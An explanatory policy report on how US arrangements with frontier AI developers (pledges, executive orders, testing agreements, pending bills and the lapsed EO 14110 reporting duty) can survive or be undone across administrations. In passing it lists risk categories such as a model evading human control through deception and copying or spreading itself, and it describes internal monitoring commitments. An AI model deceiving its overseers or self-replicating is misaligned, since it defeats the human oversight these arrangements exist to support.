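# How US Government Arrangements with AI Developers Survive Changes of Administration

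## The arrangements between Washington and AI developers since 2023

Since 2023 the United States government has dealt with leading artificial intelligence developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mainly through presidential orders, signed agreements and public pledges. Most of these dealings concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability for their time. Officials want to learn, if possible before release, whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. Congress could require the companies to allow this scrutiny, but had not done so by July 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, treats the choice between keeping the voluntary approach and setting federal requirements for testing before release as an open question.

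A non-statutory arrangement rests on an order, an agreement or a pledge, with no act of Congress requiring it. The executive branch can set one up without a vote, but a later administration may feel no commitment to it. The arrangements with AI developers have been through one change of president, from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in January 2025, and a marked shift of policy under Trump in 2026.

### The instruments and who signs them

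A statute is a bill that both houses of Congress have passed and the president has signed, or that Congress has enacted over a veto. It can require a private company to do something and penalize it for refusing. Agency rules also bind companies, but they rank below statutes and get their authority from them. Congress gives a department or commission the power to regulate a field, and the head of that body issues detailed rules, usually after publishing a draft and inviting comments. The federal government has made little use of statutes or rules for frontier models.

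An executive order is a written direction to the executive branch, signed by the president alone. The Constitution does not address such orders, and no statute grants the president a general power to issue them (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). Lawyers nonetheless treat the authority as inherent in the presidency, and an order's legal effect depends largely on the power the president relies on to issue it. According to the American Bar Association's *What Is an Executive Order*, Congress has no vote on an order and cannot simply overturn one, but it can pass legislation that makes the order hard to carry out, for instance by removing its funding. Orders instruct officials, so an order that affects a private company generally does so by directing an agency to use a power it already has. Biden's 2023 order on AI imposed its reporting duty on developers in this way.

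The 2024 testing agreements, under which two developers gave a government body access to their models for evaluation, were memoranda of understanding (MOUs). An MOU is a written agreement between an agency and another organisation, signed by a representative of each. *Domestic Memorandum of Understanding*, a chapter in the US Geological Survey's manual, gives a typical definition, describing an MOU as a written agreement that is not legally binding or not legally enforceable. The equivalent chapter at Jefferson Lab, a national physics laboratory, *Memorandum of Agreement / Memorandum of Understanding*, rules out using such documents to commit funds. These manuals from other agencies give the ordinary federal meaning of the term, but they do not settle the terms of any particular memorandum between the Commerce Department and an AI company.

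A procurement contract can look much like other arrangements on paper, but it works differently. A contracting officer signs for the government and an authorised representative signs for the company. The government pays the company, and either side can bring a legal claim over a breach. Departments normally use such contracts to buy chatbot access for their staff.

The loosest arrangement is the voluntary commitment, a public pledge that a company's executives make to a government. The pledge contains no penalty for breaking it, and the government may do no more than negotiate the wording and publish it.

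### The main events, July 2023 to September 2026

| Date | Event | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make eight pledges at the White House | Voluntary commitment |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Executive order |
| 29 August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Memoranda of understanding |
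| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Executive order |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Departmental decision |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Testing agreements |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary scheme of access to models before release | Executive order |
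| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six technology executives sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment |

The first companies to make the pledges were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Their pledges, set out in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), included having staff and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous abilities (red-teaming), guarding the weights of unreleased models (the numerical values that make up a trained model), and publishing a report on each significant release. Pledges that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. The companies intended the pledges to last until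 regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and officials called the pledges "an important bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which followed in October, was much broader, with passages on workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Its important term for frontier models is "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs, or that someone could easily modify to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order lists three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to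 obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

After that order, the Commerce Department set up AISI inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda under which AISI was to receive access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release, and to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

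Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it in a single line, as the fifty-ninth of 78 items on a list that also covers climate policy, public health and drilling off the Arctic coast. Trump also told two White House officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate, so the work already under way awaited later decisions.

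The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that AISI would be renamed CAISI. The department kept the center inside NIST and tasked it with making voluntary agreements with developers. Eleven months later, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with three more developers and disclosed that the existing partnerships had been renegotiated.

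The June 2026 order is narrower than Biden's and mostly about cybersecurity. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified benchmarking process, which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Officials were to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. Trump added a clause to prevent anyone from reading this part as authority for a mandatory licence or preclearance.

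In the one-page Accord of September 2026, the signatories promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The text quoted in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS, adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. This is a weaker expectation of regulation than in 2023, when the companies wrote that their pledges would end once regulation arrived. The president's signature does not make the Accord enforceable.

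Membership has varied between arrangements. Microsoft made the 2023 pledges and agreed to testing in May 2026, but its chief executive attended the September meeting without signing the Accord, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Of the seven companies in the July 2023 group, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also appear in both the testing announcements and the Accord.

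### Why other governments have a stake

The most capable American models belong to private firms, so a president who promises another country some openness about them, such as a warning when a model acquires a dangerous ability, is promising information that the US government does not automatically have. Someone has to test for the ability, the firm has to share the result or let officials obtain it themselves, and Washington has to be free to send it abroad. At the federal level, much of this rests on non-statutory arrangements. State law may come to supply part of it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) described a wave of state legislation on transparency plans and critical incident reporting.

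The Congressional Research Service said the June 2026 scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered models narrowly, or if the review period is too short. It also noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not include all the frontier companies and did not provide for telling the public about the tests. The access that the White House offered to arrange in June 2026 is subject to requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, which could restrict the sharing of results abroad. Whether a foreign government could receive a warning would depend on how officials and companies write those requirements.

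Foreign governments had some part in these arrangements from the beginning. Before the July 2023 ceremony, the White House consulted 20 of them on the pledges, including Britain, France, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. In his October order, Biden promised to promote AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". AISI planned to work closely with its British counterpart on the feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 the Commerce Department gave CAISI a different international role, which includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Foreign partners therefore have reason to check whether an American testing body's purpose has changed, as well as whether it still exists.

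### Text, practice and purpose

An arrangement can survive in at least three senses. Its text survives if the document stays in force, its practice if the activity continues, and its purpose if the activity still serves the same aim.

In a hypothetical case, a president orders a federal laboratory to test new AI models for their ability to help someone make a nerve agent, so that developers can fix the problem before release. One developer sends the laboratory four models a year. A new president revokes the order, but the practice survives because the developer finds the tests useful and keeps sending four models a year. A year later, a new director drops the nerve-agent tests and has the staff use the same access to measure how far American models are ahead of foreign ones. The laboratory is as busy as before, but the original purpose has not survived. If the new president had instead left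 the order in force and dismissed the laboratory's staff, the text would have survived without the practice.

The text is the easiest of the three to check, at least for executive orders, which the government publishes. Renegotiated agreements are harder to judge. Strictly speaking, the old document has not survived, but it is more useful to compare the access that the old and new versions grant. Evidence of practice includes published evaluations and statements of how many models a body has tested.

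Whether the arrangements kept their purpose takes the most judgement to decide. The Congressional Research Service described an apparent shift from AI safety under Biden's order, such as encoding human values, to AI security under Trump's, such as protection from cyberattacks. How large that shift looks depends on what the observer wanted from the arrangements. Biological and chemical weapons were among the dangers in Biden's definition and are among the risks that the Commerce Department assigned to CAISI, so someone worried mainly about these weapons could reasonably find much of the purpose intact. But discrimination, the subject of one principle in Biden's order, is not among CAISI's tasks.

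### A new president and a new policy

A change of president normally comes on a date known in advance and brings in someone who made none of the earlier promises and may have campaigned against them. Policy can also change under the same president at any time, and the person who drops an arrangement may be the one who signed it. The revocation of January 2025 followed a change of president, while the events of 2026 all took place under a single president.

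Federal AI policy shifted quickly in 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the May agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. Later that month the White House seemed ready to sign an order on AI security and had invited AI executives, but it abruptly postponed the order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) noted that the order of 2 June was nearly identical to the shelved draft. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of its tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked sixteen months earlier. The same administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which seems inconsistent with a policy of voluntary engagement.

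The September Accord may be less of a break than Crowell & Moring suggest. They read it as a further turn away from government scrutiny of models and towards what Trump called "self-policing", but a pledge by companies cannot repeal an executive order, and participation was already voluntary under the June scheme.

All this makes the record harder to interpret. It contains only one change of president, and what happened to an arrangement afterwards reflects both the election and later developments, including much more capable models. If testing expanded in 2026, the expansion may show that an administration changed its mind, which is weaker evidence that testing can survive an election. A foreign government has to allow for both a change of administration and a change of mind within one. It knows the date of the next inauguration, but it had no comparable warning of the postponement in May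 2026 or of the signing a few days later.

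## What a new administration can lawfully undo

How hard it is to end an arrangement depends mostly on its legal form. A president can revoke an executive order in an afternoon, but repealing a final agency rule often takes a year or more and can fail in court. The federal government's arrangements with AI developers have mostly taken the forms that are easiest to end.

### How each instrument ends

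A president can revoke an executive order by signing another one, without giving notice or reasons. The revocation takes effect at once unless its text sets a later date, and it is hard to challenge in court. Biden's AI order, like most executive orders, has a clause under which it creates no right enforceable against the United States. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts review how agencies make decisions, including their reasons, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under that act. A court can still block an order that violates the Constitution or a statute, but dropping a testing policy that no statute requires would normally violate neither.

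A final rule is harder to repeal. The 1946 act treats repeal as a kind of rulemaking, so the agency generally has to take public comment again and give its reasons. People harmed by the repeal can then sue. In 1981 the Reagan administration rescinded a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, and insurers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the insurers in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), partly because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags. Still, under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency has to acknowledge that it is changing course and give good reasons, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better. An administration that takes the time to follow these steps can therefore repeal most rules that no statute requires.

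Congress can cancel recent rules faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. It does this by a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate and the president's signature. Rules that an agency finishes in the last months of a presidency are especially vulnerable because the next Congress gets a new period to vote on them.

A proposed rule is not binding. The agency can withdraw it by publishing a short notice or never finish it, and courts seldom interfere. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to require reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act was still at this stage when Biden left office.

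An agency's agreement with a firm ends according to its own terms, and federal memoranda commonly let either side leave on written notice. The work can also lapse if the company stops sending models or the agency stops testing them. *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020) slightly complicates an agency's withdrawal. In that case, the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from ending a programme, created by a department memorandum, that protected from deportation people who had been brought to the country as children. The department had failed to consider how much people relied on the programme. An AI developer could make the same argument about a testing agreement, but it would probably lose, because the immigration programme gave hundreds of thousands of people permission to work, while a testing memorandum mainly gives a company technical feedback. A foreign government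 that valued the tests would struggle even to show the concrete injury that federal courts require to hear a case.

| Instrument | Who can end it | By what step | How fast | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Any sitting president | A new signed order | Same day | Almost nobody, over the revocation itself |
| Final agency rule | The agency, or Congress if the rule is recent | A new rulemaking with reasons, or a joint resolution that the president signs | Often a year or more by rulemaking; weeks or months by resolution | Companies, states and others whom a repeal by the agency harms |
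| Proposed rule | The agency | A withdrawal notice, or inaction | Same day | Rarely anyone with a realistic case |
| Agency's agreement with a firm | Either side | Notice under its terms, or simply stopping the work | Days to months | Normally nobody, if the agreement is not legally binding |
| Company pledge | The company | A public withdrawal, or quiet neglect | Same day | Nobody on the pledge itself; regulators if the company misleads the public |
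| Statute | Congress | A repeal that the president signs or that Congress passes over a veto | Months to years | People whom the repeal harms, but only on constitutional grounds |

Either the government or the company can end an agreement or a pledge, so a developer that loses interest can damage a testing programme as much as a new president can.

### What can hold a company to its pledge

Even after the government loses interest in a company's public pledge, the company can break the law if the pledge misleads the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. Under its 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC has used this power to enforce voluntary promises. It charged Facebook in 2011 with breaking its privacy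 promises to users, obtained a binding order in 2012, and collected a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violations of that order.

The FTC could bring a fairly ordinary deception case against an AI developer that advertised a model as having passed outside safety tests when no one had run them. A case over a broken promise to share safety information with the government would be harder, because the FTC would have to show that consumers relied on the promise or would have cared about it. A developer can also publicly drop a pledge, after which it is no longer misleading anyone. For a first offence, the FTC can usually obtain only an order about future conduct, with fines if the company breaks it. Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act.

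The larger weakness is that the Federal Trade Commission tends to follow the president's policy. Trump removed its two Democratic members in March 2025. Consent orders are among the commission's stronger instruments, but that December it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, citing the administration's AI Action Plan.

State law offers firmer protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A company chooses much of what goes into its framework and can amend it if it publishes its reasons. But while the framework is in effect, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour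 deadline for reporting serious incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a guide to a federal bill, groups Illinois' SB 315 with these two as closely related frontier safety laws.

No president can repeal state AI laws, but the administration has tried to weaken them. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no such authority. Congress has not helped so far. In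 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Pressure may still work without a court victory. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the suits by xAI and the Justice Department against the original act.

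A president has even less power over the EU AI Act. It applies to developers anywhere in the world that offer general-purpose models in the European Union. Those with the most capable models have to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company could avoid the act by keeping a model out of the EU, but it would give up a large market.

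A foreign government that hopes to hear about dangerous capabilities from Washington depends on Washington receiving this information itself. Incident reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and state officials may pass them to the federal government but do not have to. Reports under the RAISE Act go to New York officials and reports under the EU act go to Brussels, and no one is required to inform Washington of either. The FTC, a federal agency, can order companies to file special reports, as it did in January 2024 when it asked OpenAI, Anthropic and three of their large investors about their partnerships. Those orders produce documents about past business conduct. Federal officials can also read the frameworks and safety reports that companies publish, as anyone can. None of this replaces the access to models that a testing agreement gives. European officials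 have a legal power to obtain such access, while American officials mostly depend on companies' consent.

### The bills that would replace voluntary review

Several proposals in Congress would change that, though they differ in how much authority they would give the government. The American AI Security Act comes closest to turning the present testing scheme into law. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it and again before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by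 another 30, to check whether the model has serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A company could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, whereas review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on outside inspectors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's bill tracker, *US HB9925* (2026), showed it still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for richer companies. Large developers would publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three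 years would also hire a licensed private body to assess their safety measures continuously. All covered developers would report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

The same bill would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in court. The bill would therefore give the government reports and an emergency power to suspend work, but not routine access to every new model before release.

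Trahan is now rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The redraft would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models. In the largest change, Trahan's outline of 19 November would let state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal one. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers, and an earlier discussion draft from the two members included a three-year limit on state rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan had not released the full text of her redraft by the end of November.

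Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the draft as early and private. The bill would require testing, published safety plans, incident reports to the Commerce Department, and regular reviews by outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. To stop a release, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one of a few listed causes. No other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws. A company that the law would regulate has an obvious interest in keeping the power to block releases narrow, though requiring a judge's approval would also protect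 developers from a president acting on a whim.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework on 7 October, without legislative text. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set standards, and both the government and outside groups would test models continuously. Earlier in the year she co-sponsored a more modest bill that would write NIST's AI center into statute but keep its testing standards voluntary. That would at least stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the center by departmental decision. In September, senators from both parties were negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that this bill could include a power to block releases, but the negotiators had not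 published a text.

### The midterm result and the veto

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reported the next morning that they had flipped seven Republican-held Senate seats. By 1 December, Lau and colleagues put the margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Cantwell could return as chair of her committee, which would give her framework a better chance of a hearing. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 lapses, so the sponsors of the American AI Security Act and the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce them.

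A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, not just a majority, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans even if they all voted together. Overriding a presidential veto would be harder because it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On the December figures, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

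Trump has given mixed signals about which AI bills he would sign. On 14 September he dismissed AI executives' calls for a slower pace and called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord, which allows for later legislation. He may accept a bill with light requirements, particularly one that overrides state laws, but accepting mandatory review before release would reverse a position he took in June.

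The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who wants much stricter rules, thinks a strong standalone bill is unlikely to survive a veto. He suggests attaching smaller measures, such as money for CAISI, to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. He also sees signs of very large majorities for incident reporting and for requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems. These are a commentator's guesses rather than a count of votes, but the defence-bill route is familiar. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) is more cautious. It finds bipartisan openings but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

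Congress can get information without passing a law. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, their tracker of promised investigations, that the new majority takes over the power to subpoena. Committees can use it to demand documents and sworn testimony from AI companies, and the president cannot veto a subpoena. This lets Congress examine companies after an incident, but it does not set up regular testing of new models.

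### Whether a statute settles the matter

A statute would deal with an unwilling company, but it would do less about an unwilling president. Supporters of legislation often present it as the solution to relying on goodwill. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for binding standards.

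The TikTok law is a recent example of a statute that a president chose not to enforce. In April 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the app's US business by 19 January 2025. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. On 20 January, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, and he renewed the order several times. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced, with binding agreements in place, but Trump made no such certification in January. TikTok kept operating in the United States, and a deal for a new joint venture closed in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

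Nobody managed to make the government enforce the TikTok law, which left enforcement to the attorney general alone. Courts generally will not review a decision not to prosecute. The Supreme Court set out that position in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) and reinforced it in *United States v. Texas* (2023), when it held that two states had no standing to demand more immigration arrests. If the AI bills also left enforcement to the attorney general alone, a president who disliked them could suspend their enforcement almost as easily as he can revoke an executive order.

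Suspending enforcement of a statute does not repeal it. Trump could not remove the TikTok law without Congress, so he had to keep publicly renewing his instruction not to enforce it, and a later president could have resumed enforcement. Apple and Google took this risk seriously enough to keep TikTok out of their US app stores for more than three weeks after Trump's first order, until the attorney general gave them written assurances. ByteDance eventually gave up majority control of the US business, although some members of Congress questioned whether the deal met the terms of the law. Revoking an executive order ends a company's duties under it, but a company that violates an unenforced statute may still be liable after the president leaves office.

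How well an AI statute would resist neglect depends on its drafting. The American AI Security Act would let a company release its model if the government failed to finish the review on time. An administration that opposed the law could therefore understaff the reviews and let the deadlines pass, without announcing that it was not enforcing the law. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it could choose never to do so.

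The FRONTIER Act is better protected in one respect, since state attorneys general who opt in could enforce its reporting and audit duties if the federal government would not. But a future administration could lawfully narrow its coverage somewhat. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, so that the act covered fewer developers, but could not lower them. Each increase would have to go through notice and comment, reflect which developers present catastrophic risk, and wait at least 180 days to take effect. Trahan's proposal to preserve stronger state laws would add a further safeguard, because California and New York could keep enforcing their own rules while the federal statute went unenforced.

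## What happened to the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Some bills before Congress would require AI developers to report to the federal government. Developers had a version of this duty for about a year under section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department collected one round of answers from companies in 2024 and was still working on a permanent rule when Trump revoked the order.

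### What developers had to report

Biden told the commerce secretary to collect information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), companies had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how the companies protected those weights, the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response to those results.

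The tests were meant to follow guidance from NIST. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: help for non-state groups in making biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. The duty was only to report information, so a company could release a model that had done badly on every test as long as it reported the results.

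The order set interim thresholds, which the secretary could update. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Biden gave no reason for the difference, but biological models tend to be much smaller than chatbots and may be more directly useful for designing pathogens. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power, even if they trained no models themselves.

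Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where he considers this necessary or appropriate for administering the act. This power explicitly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. President Obama had delegated it to the Commerce Department in 2012, and the department had passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. Wilfully refusing to answer one of the bureau's mandatory surveys is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the risk of prosecution would presumably deter its executives.

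Critics doubted that a law about industrial capacity could support a reporting scheme about AI safety. The department answered in the Federal Register notice proposing the permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It argued that makers of missiles, aircraft and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the underlying models were reliable and hard to sabotage. It also wanted to prepare the defense industry for enemies who might use the same models. This argument seems fairly strong for a single survey, which closely resembles the industry studies the act mentions. It is weaker for a permanent duty to report dangerous capabilities, since many of those capabilities would matter just as much if no defense contractor bought the model. No court ruled on the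 question before the order ended.

### One survey and an unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the bureau sent its mandatory survey to companies that officials had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The September notice describes the information as already collected. The law firm Wilson Sonsini likewise told clients in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that major AI developers and providers of computing power had responded.

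So companies did report, but neither document names any of them. The closest to a named case is EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that released a protein-design model called ESM3 in June 2024. The model was above the biological threshold, and the company told *Nature* that it had been in touch with the White House science office about it. This does not confirm that the company reported to the Commerce Department.

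The Defense Production Act protects information that a company submits in confidence, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defense. The Commerce Department promised this protection for everything it received under the proposed rule. Even while the reporting duty was in force, therefore, a foreign government would have had no right to see the reports and would have depended on the president deciding to share them.

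The proposed rule would have replaced the one-off survey with quarterly reports. A company above the thresholds would tell the bureau about its relevant activities that quarter and its plans for the next six months. The bureau would follow up with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Companies that had already completed the survey would report only changes. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report, so the bureau would have been less likely to lose track of a developer between large training runs.

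The department published this proposal on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order. Comments closed on 11 October, 101 days before the inauguration, and the department issued no final rule before then. In the notice, the department based the proposal on the order's instructions, so the revocation removed the proposal's stated basis.

A final rule would have been harder to remove, though perhaps only slightly. Rules under the Defense Production Act are exempt from most of the usual rulemaking procedures, but the government normally still has to publish them and allow at least 30 days for comment. The Biden administration never finalized the rule, so its successor did not have to take these steps.

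### Which models were above the threshold

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the computing power used to train well-known models. Developers rarely publish the figure, so Epoch often works it out from the number of chips and the length of training. EvolutionaryScale published its own figure for ESM3.

| Model | Training operations | Threshold | Multiple of threshold | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
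| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | Released March 2023, before the order |
| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale) | About 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 11 | Released June 2024, while the order was in force |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | About 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 4.6 | Main training finished by 3 January 2025; released 17 February 2025 |

The duty would not have applied to GPT-4 even if OpenAI had trained it a year later, since it used a fifth of the threshold computation. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, which was also well below the threshold. Biden had set the general threshold to cover the next generation of models. Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok-3 are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than four to put either model on the other side of the threshold.

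Grok-3 was clearly above the reporting threshold, and xAI did the model's main training while the order was in force. On 3 January 2025, 17 days before the order was revoked, Elon Musk announced that this training was complete. xAI released the model four weeks after the revocation. It probably did much of its testing of the finished model between the announcement and the release, so the red-team results, arguably the most useful part of a report, may not have existed until the duty had ended.

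It is also uncertain whether xAI ever owed a report. Without a final rule, a developer had to report only what the bureau asked it for, and the bureau has not published a list of the companies it surveyed. A developer that started a large training run after the survey could have crossed the threshold without having to report it unless the bureau asked.

The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second at one site, with fast connections between the machines. At that speed, a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. Real training often runs at less than half of the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2024, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so around 50,000 of them would reach the threshold. xAI trained Grok-3 on a cluster of about 100,000. Cluster reports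 could therefore have given officials some warning of a large training run before it began, without relying on the developer's account of its plans.

### The revocation and the order of 23 January

The revocation was predictable, because the Republican Party's platform had promised since July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order. From then on, any company or foreign government could assume that whether the duty survived would depend on the November election.

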